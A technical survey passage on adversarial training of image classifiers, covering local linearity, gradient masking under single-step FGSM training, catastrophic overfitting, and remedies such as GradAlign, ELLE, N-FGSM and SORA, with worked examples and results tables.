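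$$M(x) > \varepsilon\|\nabla M(x)\|_1 + \tau ,$$

and FGSM succeeds if

$$M(x) < \varepsilon\|\nabla M(x)\|_1 - \tau .$$

For a linear classifier $\tau = 0$, and the two conditions meet at the formula for $\varepsilon_{\min}$.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument concerns the case where the slope term exceeds the margin. At a budget of 8/255, a margin of 5 survives a linear attack only if $\|\nabla M\|_1$ is below about 159, or an average of 0.05 per coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image. A network can easily exceed this. Adversarial training reduces the slope term relative to the margin, and it also reduces $\tau$. The network becomes more linear in that it is easier to predict from its tangent, but less like the steep linear model in the original argument.

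Robustness depends more on the slope than on $\tau$. A network with $\tau = 0$ is vulnerable if its slope is steep, and FGSM then finds the worst perturbation in a single step, while a network with a moderate $\tau$ can be robust if its slope is small. Low curvature is useful mainly because the slope at the image then describes the rest of the box. For random networks, the proofs of near-linearity at the scale of a perturbation show only that the slope at the image describes the box in this way. These networks are vulnerable because their slope is large relative to their output.

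Neither condition compares the gradients at different inputs, so the tangent can differ from one input to the next. A network can therefore satisfy the robust condition at every input and still be far from any single affine function.

### XOR: robust without one slope everywhere

The XOR problem is a small example. Its four inputs are $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and the label is $y = x_1 x_2$, which is $1$ if the two coordinates have the same sign and $-1$ otherwise. Then $y x_1 = x_2$ and $y x_2 = x_1$ both average to zero over the four points, so $\mathbb{E}[yx] = 0$. By the threshold for linear classifiers, the best linear classifier is therefore constant at every budget, including zero. No linear classifier gets all four points right, since the sum of $y(w^\top x + b)$ over them is zero for any $w$ and $b$.

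Four ReLU units can compute

$$f(x) = |x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2| ,$$

because $|t| = \max(t,0) + \max(-t,0)$. The size of $f$ is twice the smaller of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, and its sign is positive exactly when the two coordinates have the same sign. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change the sign of either coordinate, so $f$ classifies every perturbed point correctly, and its margin is at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$. With a budget of 1, the attacker can move all four points to the origin, and no classifier can tell them apart.

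This network is robust at every budget for which robustness is possible, but it is not affine on any box around the data. At $(1,1)$, for example, $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, so the point lies on a kink. Tilting the kinks removes them from the boxes. Let

$$f_\kappa(x) = |x_1 + \kappa x_2| - |x_1 - \kappa x_2| .$$

For any positive $\kappa$, the function $f_\kappa$ has the same sign as $f$, so it is just as robust. With $\kappa = 1/3$ and a budget of at most 0.5, every hidden unit is stable at every data point. $f_\kappa$ equals $\tfrac23 x_2$ on the boxes to the right of the vertical axis and $-\tfrac23 x_2$ on the boxes to the left, so one gradient step solves the inner maximisation exactly.

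The same network is as far from globally linear as it could be. Its two slopes are opposites, and the best affine fit to its outputs on the four points is zero everywhere and explains none of their variation. If training pushed a network to within $\tau$ of one affine function on these data, its average logistic loss could not fall below $\log 2 - \tau$. Global near-linearity would therefore prevent the network from learning this problem, with or without an attacker.

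### When a linear classifier is accurate but not robust

On XOR a linear classifier fails even without an attacker. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied a problem that a linear classifier can solve on clean inputs but not on attacked ones. Each input is a combination of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i M_i ,$$

where the patterns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_i$ are non-zero for any one input, and $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$. The non-zero coefficients have absolute values between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1, and the input has length about 1. The label is the sign of $\sum_i w^\star_i z_i$, where all the $w^\star_i$ have similar sizes.

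A linear classifier with weight vector $\sum_i w^\star_i M_i$ labels every clean input correctly. Its score is typically about 1 and its weight vector has length about $\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ changes its prediction. The attacker changes all $d$ coefficients slightly, including those that were zero, and their effects on the score add up. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that no other linear classifier can withstand perturbations of this length.

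A better classifier ignores every coefficient smaller than $1/(2\sqrt k)$. An attacker then needs a perturbation of length at least $1/(2\sqrt k)$ to switch on even one absent pattern. Shorter perturbations can act only through the $k$ patterns that are present, so a perturbation of length $\rho$ changes the score by about $\sqrt k\,\rho$ instead of $\sqrt d\,\rho$. The classifier therefore withstands perturbations much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$. With a million patterns and 100 present at a time, the critical length is on the order of 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the linear classifier.

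ReLU units with a bias can apply this threshold. The resulting network has a small slope around each input that depends only on the patterns present there, so inputs with different patterns have different slopes. The gain in robustness comes from this variation in slope, as in the XOR network, so a single affine function cannot provide it.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary gradient descent does not find this solution. It trains a two-layer ReLU network to nearly perfect clean accuracy, and many hidden units learn mainly one pattern. But each unit also picks up a tiny amount of nearly every other pattern, which they call a dense mixture. The mixture contributes little on a clean input because only a few patterns are present. An attacker can make the mixture in every unit respond by adding a little of all the patterns, in the direction of $\sum_i w^\star_i M_i$ or its opposite. A perturbation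 slightly shorter than $1/\sqrt k$ is enough to bring robust accuracy close to zero.

This happens even with unlimited training data and a penalty on the weights, so overfitting is not the cause, unlike in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries. The harmful direction depends on the data, not the network's random starting weights, so the same perturbation fools independently trained networks.

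Adversarial training then removes the dense mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training on examples from a single-step attack gives the network nearly perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation of the same length, not only those the attack finds. The weight vectors of most hidden units barely change direction during this training. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that, like linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training, are too simple to be robust on this problem.

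The theorem relies on several simplifications. Adversarial training starts from a normally trained network, the biases grow on a fixed schedule, and random noise inside the ReLU units smooths their gradients. The data also suit networks that detect one pattern at a time.

Experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 support parts of the account. After ordinary training, a ResNet-34 had more than 80% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training from that point gave more than 65% on clean images and 42% under attack, while most weight vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more with their earlier values. In an adversarially trained AlexNet, about 4% of the first-layer features were enough on average to reconstruct an image, as the sparse model would predict. These experiments did not measure how linear the networks were around each image, so they support the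 account of what adversarial training removes more than they support any claim about linearity.

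## How single-step training produces networks that defeat the one-step attack

Replacing PGD with FGSM removes most of the extra cost of adversarial training, but it also changes the objective. The loss at the FGSM point takes the place of the inner maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(\theta,\, x + \delta_\theta,\, y) .$$

Here $\delta_\theta$ is the FGSM perturbation, which depends on the parameters through the gradient. The FGSM point lies inside the box, so its loss never exceeds the true maximum. For each input,

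$$L(\theta, x+\delta_\theta, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - s(\theta, x), \qquad s \ge 0,$$

where $s$ is the shortfall of the attack. If the loss is linear in the box, the shortfall is zero and single-step training minimises the original objective. If the loss can bend, training can lower the left-hand side in two ways. It can reduce the worst-case loss, or it can increase the shortfall.

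### Two minimisers

For flexible networks, the first way leads to a robust network and the second to the masked solution. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, compares the masked solution to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend. The masked solution is possible because the parameters appear twice in the objective, in the loss and in the gradient that FGSM follows.

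A small example shows how both minima can arise. Let $t$ run from 0 at the input to 1 at the FGSM point, and let the margin of a two-class network along this line be

$$M(t) = 3 - a t + b \max(t - \tfrac12,\, 0).$$

The last term is a ReLU unit that switches on halfway to the FGSM point. With $a = 8$ and $b = 0$, the margin is linear and falls to −5 at the FGSM point, so the network misclassifies that point. Setting $a = 0$ gives a margin of 3 everywhere and a loss of 0.05. Setting $a = 8$ and $b = 16$ gives the same margin and loss at the FGSM point, but halfway there the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. FGSM misses this negative margin because it uses only the slope at $t = 0$.

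Training can avoid the dip. Gradient descent on $a$ and $b$ from $a = 8$, $b = 0$ reaches a margin of 3 at the FGSM point when $a = 1.6$ and $b = 3.2$. The smallest margin on the line is then 2.2, so the solution is robust.

FGSM uses only the signs of the input gradient, and a small change in the parameters almost never flips a sign, so no single update directly trains the network to weaken the attack. An update lowers the loss at one corner of the box, and its effect on the loss elsewhere in the box depends on the network.

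### Inception v3 before and after single-step training

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the masked solution in Inception v3, a convolutional network that Kurakin and colleagues had already trained on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs. The training used a one-step attack that moves each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, with budgets of up to 16/256. The table compares this network with an ordinarily trained Inception v3, which has the same 22.0% error on clean images.

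| Measurement | Ordinary training | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the one-step attack, as a share of the loss from an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under the one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under a two-step attack | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Error under a random step followed by the one-step attack | 80.0% | 64.8% |

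The gradient norm rose, which rules out a flat loss around the images as the reason the one-step attack is weak. A flat loss would have been desirable.

The attack spent half its perturbation budget on a step in a random direction and the other half on a gradient step. Against the network with single-step training, it was more effective than two gradient steps. The gradient at the image was therefore a worse direction for the first step than a random one, which suggests that the loss bends sharply close to the images.

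The single-step network also had higher error on perturbations made on four other networks (35.2% to 36.3%) than on its own (26.6%). The ordinary network showed the usual pattern, with an error of 69.6% on its own perturbations and at most 43.8% on any other network's. Perturbations made on the single-step network were also weaker against other networks. They gave an ordinary Inception v4 an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those from the ordinary Inception v3.

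Several independent measurements agree, which is strong evidence for masking. They are weaker evidence that training destroyed an earlier linearity, because the one-step attack reached only 19% of the iterative attack's loss even on the ordinary network, and the iterative attack gives only a lower bound on the true maximum loss.

### Training on perturbations from other networks

If single-step training fails because the network's parameters influence the attack, one remedy is to generate some of the perturbations on other networks with fixed parameters. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues alternated at random between these perturbations and ones made on the current network. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so perturbations from a fixed network reasonably approximate the worst case, and training cannot weaken them.

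The strongest of the attacks made on networks that had played no part in training gave the single-step Inception v3 an error of 40.8%. The error was 34.0% with two fixed networks in training and 33.4% with three. The one-step attack also recovered some of its strength, with its loss rising from 7% of the iterative attack's loss to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three. Clean error rose from 22.0% to 23.6% and 24.2%, respectively.

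However, an attacker who knew the network's parameters could still defeat it. Iterative attacks and the one-step attack with a random first step caused about as much error as they had on the single-step network. The remedy reduces the masking and protects against transferred attacks but does not reach the robust minimum.

The other remedy is to use multi-step attacks during training, which takes much more computation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argued that even these can leave a similar fault on MNIST. Their network trained on $\ell_\infty$ PGD examples kept 92.8% accuracy against an ordinary attack of limited Euclidean length, but 0.0% against one that used second-order information. They did not see this on CIFAR-10.

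### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that a small change made FGSM training work against strong attacks, although the earlier results had seemed to confirm that it was useless. They started each perturbation at a random point in the box, took one gradient step from there, and clipped the result back into the box. The table gives the results for PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, attacked by PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

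| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training took about 12 minutes with FGSM and 69 minutes with PGD. For small convolutional networks on MNIST, an exact verifier proved 96.8% of test digits safe at a perturbation budget of 0.1 after FGSM training, and 96.7% after PGD training. Single-step training can therefore reach the robust minimum.

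The two runs that ended at 0.00% were reasonably robust for a while, and then their accuracy against PGD fell to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They detected it by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch at the end of each epoch. By stopping training when it appeared, they kept 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy against PGD in the two failed settings.

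*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weak attack. The network does not overfit to its training images. In the paper's example, a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 13, and accuracy against FGSM jumped on the test images as well as on the training images. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) identifies the collapse with the masked solution. Plain FGSM training still has this limitation, and *SORA* (2026) includes it only as a baseline.

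Wong and colleagues suspected that networks collapse because the training perturbations lack variety. FGSM from the image changes every coordinate by 0 or $\pm\varepsilon$, so the network never trains on anything in between. A step of $2\varepsilon$ from a random start has the same effect, because after clipping every coordinate lands on $\pm\varepsilon$. The perturbations that PGD found support this, since on a collapsed network they lay mostly between the image and the edge of the box, whereas on a robust network they lay near the edge.

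But the random start also weakens the attack. With a step of $\varepsilon$, half of the coordinates end at the limit and the rest end between the original value and the limit, so the average change is three quarters of the limit. The experiments do not separate the benefit of variety from that of a smaller perturbation.

The outcome also depends on the random seed. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained networks with ten seeds using the random first step of Tramèr and colleagues, which has a fixed size in every coordinate. Accuracy against PGD averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so some runs must have done far better than others. When they used their own random start and a full step, accuracy averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

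### A dip between the image and the FGSM point

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined the line from an image to its FGSM point. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a random start, a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255. The same settings had given Wong and colleagues their best FGSM result in 30 epochs, but Kim, Lee and Lee trained for 200 epochs and the network collapsed.

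In the 71st epoch, after about 240 batches, accuracy against 7-step PGD began to fall rapidly while accuracy against FGSM rose. The average PGD perturbation shrank, and the squared gradient norm peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. For a photograph of a dog, the network classified both the image and the FGSM point correctly before the collapse. After one more update, it still classified both correctly but misclassified a stretch between them, which grew as training continued. In the example with $a = 8$ and $b = 16$, the misclassified stretch runs from $t = 0.375$ to $t = 0.625$.

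To measure this, Kim and colleagues took the images that the network classified correctly both before the attack and at the FGSM point, and defined distortion as the share that it misclassified at any of 100 points in between. Distortion first appeared in epoch 22, at the same time as a drop in PGD accuracy. It vanished around epoch 45 and the network became robust again, which shows that a network can leave the masked solution after entering it. Distortion returned permanently after epoch 72. Training against two-step PGD produced no distortion at any point.

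Two other studies reported the same shape. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found the misclassified stretch in another FGSM-trained network. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), the loss of a collapsed ResNet-18 was highest in the middle of the perturbation budget. That paper also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 sorted by gradient norm, and as the step size grew, those trained on the subsets with the largest gradients collapsed first.

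Kim and colleagues blamed the collapse on the fixed length of the step rather than its direction. To test this, they kept the FGSM direction and checked a few equally spaced points along it. They trained on the nearest point that the network misclassified, or on the full step if it misclassified none. With three points, the network did not collapse and reached 33.9% accuracy against 50-step PGD. Training took 3.9 hours, compared with 3.2 for the version that collapsed. When they instead gave every image the same step length, equal to the average this method had chosen in each epoch, the network collapsed, so the length has to suit the individual image.

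This is good evidence about the cause, because the failure went away while the direction stayed the same. It does not show that the FGSM direction is good enough, since training on 7-step PGD gave 40.5% accuracy, in 11.1 hours. Checking a few points can also miss a narrow dip. In the example, three points on the line fall at one third, two thirds and 1, all outside the misclassified stretch.

### Training examples whose loss falls under attack

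After a collapse, FGSM often lowers the loss it is meant to raise. The collapsed CIFAR-10 network of Kim and colleagues had 84.5% accuracy on clean test images and 95.1% on FGSM examples. When they attacked only the images that the network already classified correctly, the figure was 84.4%, so more than ten points of the 95.1% came from images that the network misclassified until FGSM perturbed them. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a collapsed network had 26.2% accuracy on clean images, 49.0% on FGSM examples and 0.0% against PGD.

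Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, called a training example abnormal if its loss falls when the one-step attack moves it from its random starting point. They counted these examples while training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. A few existed in the early epochs, and the loss surface around them was visibly more curved than around other examples. In the ninth epoch, accuracy against PGD fell from its peak to almost zero in 18 updates, and the number of abnormal examples rose to 19 times its earlier level. An epoch later, it was 66 times the earlier level.

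Lin and colleagues proposed a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted loss produces a few abnormal examples, training on them distorts the loss further, and the added distortion produces more abnormal examples. The timing fits this account, since the attack's effect on the logits grew sharply at the collapse for abnormal examples but only an epoch later for normal ones.

But a masked solution also produces abnormal examples, so a rising count could be a symptom of the collapse rather than a cause. Interventions are better evidence, and their results are mixed. Dropping the abnormal examples from training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A further experiment added a penalty with three parts. The first part counts the abnormal examples, the second measures how far their loss falls, and the third limits how much the attack changes their logits, compared with normal examples.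 The first two parts, alone or together, left 0.00% accuracy against PGD. Every version that included the third part avoided this, and all three together gave 23.87%. The third part limits how strongly the network responds to the perturbation, so its success does not show that the abnormal examples themselves start the collapse.

The next table gives their results for CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, measured as accuracy against 50-step PGD. N-FGSM is a variant that starts from a wider range of random points and does not clip the perturbation afterwards.

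| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with the penalty on abnormal examples | 46.1% | 32.2% | 23.9% | 10.6% |
| N-FGSM | 47.9% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 8.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps (20 at 32/255) | 50.7% | 38.6% | 29.3% | 16.1% |

A random start therefore only changes the budget at which training fails. The penalty adds almost no time, 11.2 seconds per epoch instead of 11.0, but it performs worse than PGD training at every budget. Lin and colleagues also found abnormal examples in networks trained with multi-step attacks, so a few such examples need not lead to collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews many such methods, including some that directly penalise nonlinearity of the loss, and concludes that these variants do not adequately explain the mechanism.

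### Low one-step loss with and without robustness

In a linear two-class classifier the shortfall $s$ is always zero, so a low one-step loss after training means the classifier is robust. A masked network also has a low one-step loss, but almost any stronger attack breaks it.

The size of the gradient helps tell them apart. If the loss is linear across the box, a low one-step loss implies a small gradient, so a low one-step loss with a large gradient means the loss is nonlinear inside the box. Both networks described above, Inception v3 after single-step training and the CIFAR-10 network of Kim and colleagues after its collapse, fit this pattern.

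A network can be more accurate than another against FGSM and still be less robust. Kim and colleagues trained a second network on 7-step PGD examples. It had 51.5% accuracy against FGSM and 40.5% against 50-step PGD. The collapsed network had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.1% against 50-step PGD.

Fully connected networks seem to fall between the linear classifier and the masked network. Tramèr and colleagues trained one with four hidden layers of 300 units on MNIST, alongside several convolutional networks, using a budget of 0.3. After ordinary training, FGSM reached 49% of the loss of a strong iterative attack on the fully connected network and between 17% and 25% on the convolutional ones. After FGSM training, it reached 16% on the fully connected network and 0% or 1% on the three convolutional networks trained without randomly dropping input pixels. Tramèr and colleagues concluded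 that the fully connected network had stayed very close to linear and was therefore less prone to the masked solution.

The errors support the comparison between the fully connected network and the three convolutional networks, although "very close to linear" overstates the linearity of a network on which FGSM finds 16% of the available loss. After FGSM training, the fully connected network still misclassified 25.5% of its own FGSM examples, against 2.2% to 4.3% for the convolutional networks. Adding a random first step raised its error to 47.5%, less than double, but multiplied the convolutional networks' error by about five to nine. The fully connected network was not robust, but its training loss understated its vulnerability less than theirs did.

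## Whether keeping the loss locally linear prevents the failure

If a two-class network's logits are affine across the box, one gradient step finds the worst perturbation, so the masked solution is possible only when the logits are not affine there. Adding a penalty on the loss's local nonlinearity to single-step training keeps some networks robust that would otherwise collapse, but it fails on other datasets and architectures. Several remedies that don't target linearity work about as well.

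### Three penalties on non-linearity

Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss at an input and $g$ its gradient there. In 2019, Qin and colleagues proposed penalising the largest error that the tangent at $x$ makes anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top g\big| .$$

For every allowed perturbation, $\ell(x+\delta)$ is at most $\ell(x) + |\delta^\top g| + \gamma(x)$. Training with the local linearity regulariser minimises a weighted version of this sum, taken at the perturbation with the largest tangent error. Finding that perturbation is an inner maximisation, so each update needs several gradient steps. In the reported experiments, the method worked with fewer steps than PGD training, but it still takes more computation than FGSM training.

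Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who wrote *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, turned gradient alignment into a penalty called GradAlign:

$$\Omega(x) = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\, \nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random point in the box. Training adds a multiple of $\Omega$ to the loss on FGSM examples. To update the parameters, it has to differentiate the two input gradients a second time, which is slow and needs memory.

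ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses only loss values. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the box and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and sets $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$. The penalty is

$$E = \big(\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big)^2 ,$$

which is zero if the loss is linear between the two points. For a quadratic loss with second-derivative matrix $H$, it equals $\tfrac14\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2(v^\top H v)^2$ with $v = x_b - x_a$. ELLE therefore penalises curvature, like the CURE penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but needs no extra gradients.

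*SORA* counts two forward and two backward passes per batch for FGSM training, and eleven of each for training on 10-step PGD. GradAlign and ELLE each add one forward pass to FGSM's and need about three times the memory. The count leaves out GradAlign's second differentiation, so it understates the computation GradAlign needs. In practice, ELLE took twice as long as the SORA method, which makes as many passes as FGSM training.

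The penalties differ on the earlier example, in which the margin dips to −1 halfway to the FGSM point in the masked network but only to 2.2 in the robust one. The largest tangent error on the line is 1.07 for the masked network and 0.08 for the robust one. ELLE, computed from the two ends and the midpoint, is 1.60 and 0.003. The gradient alignment penalty is the same for both networks, because the slope reverses at the midpoint in each and the cosine between gradients from the two halves is therefore −1. Since this penalty ignores the gradient's length, it can be as large for a harmless kink as for a harmful one.

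### A collapse with only a few filters

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that catastrophic overfitting occurs even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, where a single filter could make the loss strongly non-linear.

For example, a filter could have weights $(1, -2, 1)$ on three neighbouring pixels, followed by a bias of $-2\varepsilon$ and a ReLU. Where the brightness changes evenly, as in $(0.3, 0.4, 0.5)$, the weighted sum is zero, so the unit is off and contributes nothing to the gradient that FGSM follows. A perturbation of $(\varepsilon, -\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ raises the sum to $4\varepsilon$, and the unit switches on halfway there. If its output adds to the correct class, the unit cancels the attack near its endpoint, as the ReLU unit did in the earlier margin example. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in the image, so a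 few changed weights can have a large effect.

### Where the penalties work and where they fail

The alignment penalty makes little difference on CIFAR-10 with short training at the usual budget of 8/255. *SORA* trained PreAct ResNet-18 and attacked it with PGD at other budgets.

| Training method | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 71.8% | 62.7% | 41.9% | 24.4% | 10.6% |
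| The same, with gradient alignment | 71.6% | 61.6% | 42.0% | 23.4% | 10.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |

The random start alone prevented the collapse in these runs, so the penalty had no collapse to prevent. The penalty helps more when training lasts longer. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) quotes a benchmark in which each method trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. Against AutoAttack, FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1% accuracy across seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, while GradAlign averaged 48.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

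*SORA* also tested each method with fixed settings on harder problems, including PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The next table shows accuracy against 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | PathMNIST, PreAct ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| FGSM, random start | 47.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
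| GradAlign | 47.0% | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| ELLE | 45.1% | 0.7% | 40.5% |
| N-FGSM | 48.7% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| SORA | 48.6% | 27.9% | 43.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.6% | 29.6% | 54.5% |

GradAlign failed on PathMNIST at all five penalty weights tested, from 0.2 to 1.0, with a best accuracy of 8.7%. The sweep lists only accuracies, so we can't tell whether the penalty failed to keep the gradients aligned or the network collapsed despite aligned gradients.

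ELLE prevented the collapse on PathMNIST. Its failure on CIFAR-100, where the network had only 2.2% accuracy on clean images, has a different cause. On wide networks the penalty can reach values around $10^{20}$, which overflow and ruin the training. Raising the penalty's weight from 1,000 to 16,000 increased accuracy against PGD from 40.5% to 44.2% on PathMNIST but reduced it from 45.1% to 40.7% on CIFAR-10. Penalising non-linearity can therefore prevent the collapse, but the strength needed varies between datasets, and too strong a penalty reduces robustness.

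### Cause or symptom

A collapsed network's loss is never locally linear. It is harder to determine whether a smaller departure from linearity comes first and causes the collapse.

The timing suggests that keeping the loss locally linear might prevent the failure. *SORA* reports batch-by-batch measurements from an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10. Gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3,775. Accuracy against FGSM and accuracy against PGD visibly diverged only around batch 3,825, and alignment then dropped to about zero. The number of abnormal examples, whose loss falls under attack, rose only after the accuracies had diverged. This increase is therefore unlikely to have triggered the failure, contrary to what Lin and colleagues believed.

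Pan found a longer warning in the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD attack. In three runs with different seeds, the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy against PGD fell. In a separate comparison of two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the cosine was 0.82 before the collapse and 0.00 after.

Timing alone does not establish a cause. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, whereas a cosine changes continuously, so the cosine may simply be the more sensitive measure of one underlying change in the weights. It also has a blind spot. The *SORA* team proved that for a small step of length $\alpha$ along a direction $v$,

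$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|},$$

where $h_\perp$ is the part of $h$ at right angles to the gradient. A loss that curves only along its own gradient keeps a cosine of one until the slope reverses.

Some networks also stay robust with a loss that is far from linear. Networks trained with SORA on PathMNIST did not collapse, although their accuracy was 12 points lower against 10-step PGD (43.6%) than against FGSM (55.6%) and their gradients were less aligned on average than on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues also prevented the collapse without any penalty on the loss, by choosing the step length for each image.

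The evidence fits a feedback loop better than a one-way cause. Curvature in the loss weakens the one-step attack, and training on the weaker attack lets the loss curve further. This resembles the vicious circle that Lin and colleagues describe, but it doesn't require abnormal examples. If this reading is right, a linearity penalty breaks the loop by limiting the curvature, and a better attack breaks it by staying effective when the loss curves.

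### Noise instead of a penalty

De Jorge and colleagues showed in 2022 that more noise can also prevent the collapse. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on the unclipped perturbation

$$\delta = \eta + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta_i \text{ uniform in } [-2\varepsilon,\, 2\varepsilon].$$

It has no penalty on non-linearity and makes no more passes than FGSM training. In the *SORA* experiments on CIFAR-10, its accuracy against 10-step PGD was 66.4%, 48.7%, 37.5% and 29.2% at training budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. At a budget of 8, its accuracies against FGSM and PGD differed by less than five points, so the loss stayed fairly linear even without the penalty.

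Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller, and that randomness itself matters little. N-FGSM is a problem for this explanation because it avoids the collapse with larger perturbations. If the gradient's signs are unrelated to the noise, an N-FGSM perturbation has a root-mean-square size of about $1.53\varepsilon$ per coordinate, compared with about $0.82\varepsilon$ for a random start followed by a step of $\varepsilon$ and clipping.

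But noise doesn't always work. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM kept only 1.9% accuracy against AutoAttack. Halving the step size raised its accuracy against PGD on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%.

### Accounts that blame the perturbation

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, started from the observation that networks collapse under $\ell_\infty$ training but not under $\ell_2$ training, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They defined a family of one-step attacks between the two:

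$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

With $p = 2$ the perturbation points along the gradient, and as $p$ grows it approaches FGSM. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, $p \geq 32$ gave better robustness at first but ended in collapse. Lower values avoided the collapse but gave less robustness.

Their explanation is that the gradient becomes concentrated in a few coordinates while FGSM still moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$. They measure the concentration by $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, which is roughly the number of coordinates that matter. If 100 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image have equal gradient magnitude and the rest have zero gradient, the measure is 100, and the cosine between the $\ell_2$ and the FGSM perturbation is $\sqrt{100/3072} \approx 0.18$. Most of the FGSM perturbation's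 length is then in coordinates where the linear approximation predicts almost no gain, so even mild curvature can determine whether the loss rises. Their training method lowers $p$ when the gradient is concentrated, and reaches competitive robustness without noise or a penalty.

Unlike the linearity account, this one predicts that a network can collapse because its gradients become concentrated, even if the curvature of its loss stays the same. The opening observation is weaker evidence than it looks. The $\ell_2$ runs used a budget of 32/255, and an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 is about fourteen times as long in $\ell_2$ norm, so either the size of the perturbation or the choice of norm could explain the difference.

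*SORA* attributes the collapse to the fixed length of the attack, as Kim and colleagues did. In its experiments, an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network attacked with FGSM had an accuracy of 38.2% at a budget of 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Accuracy against PGD was below 0.2% at all three budgets. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting because the network is accurate only at certain step lengths. If this explanation is right, FGSM accuracy should rise and fall in this way, and varying the step length should prevent the collapse.

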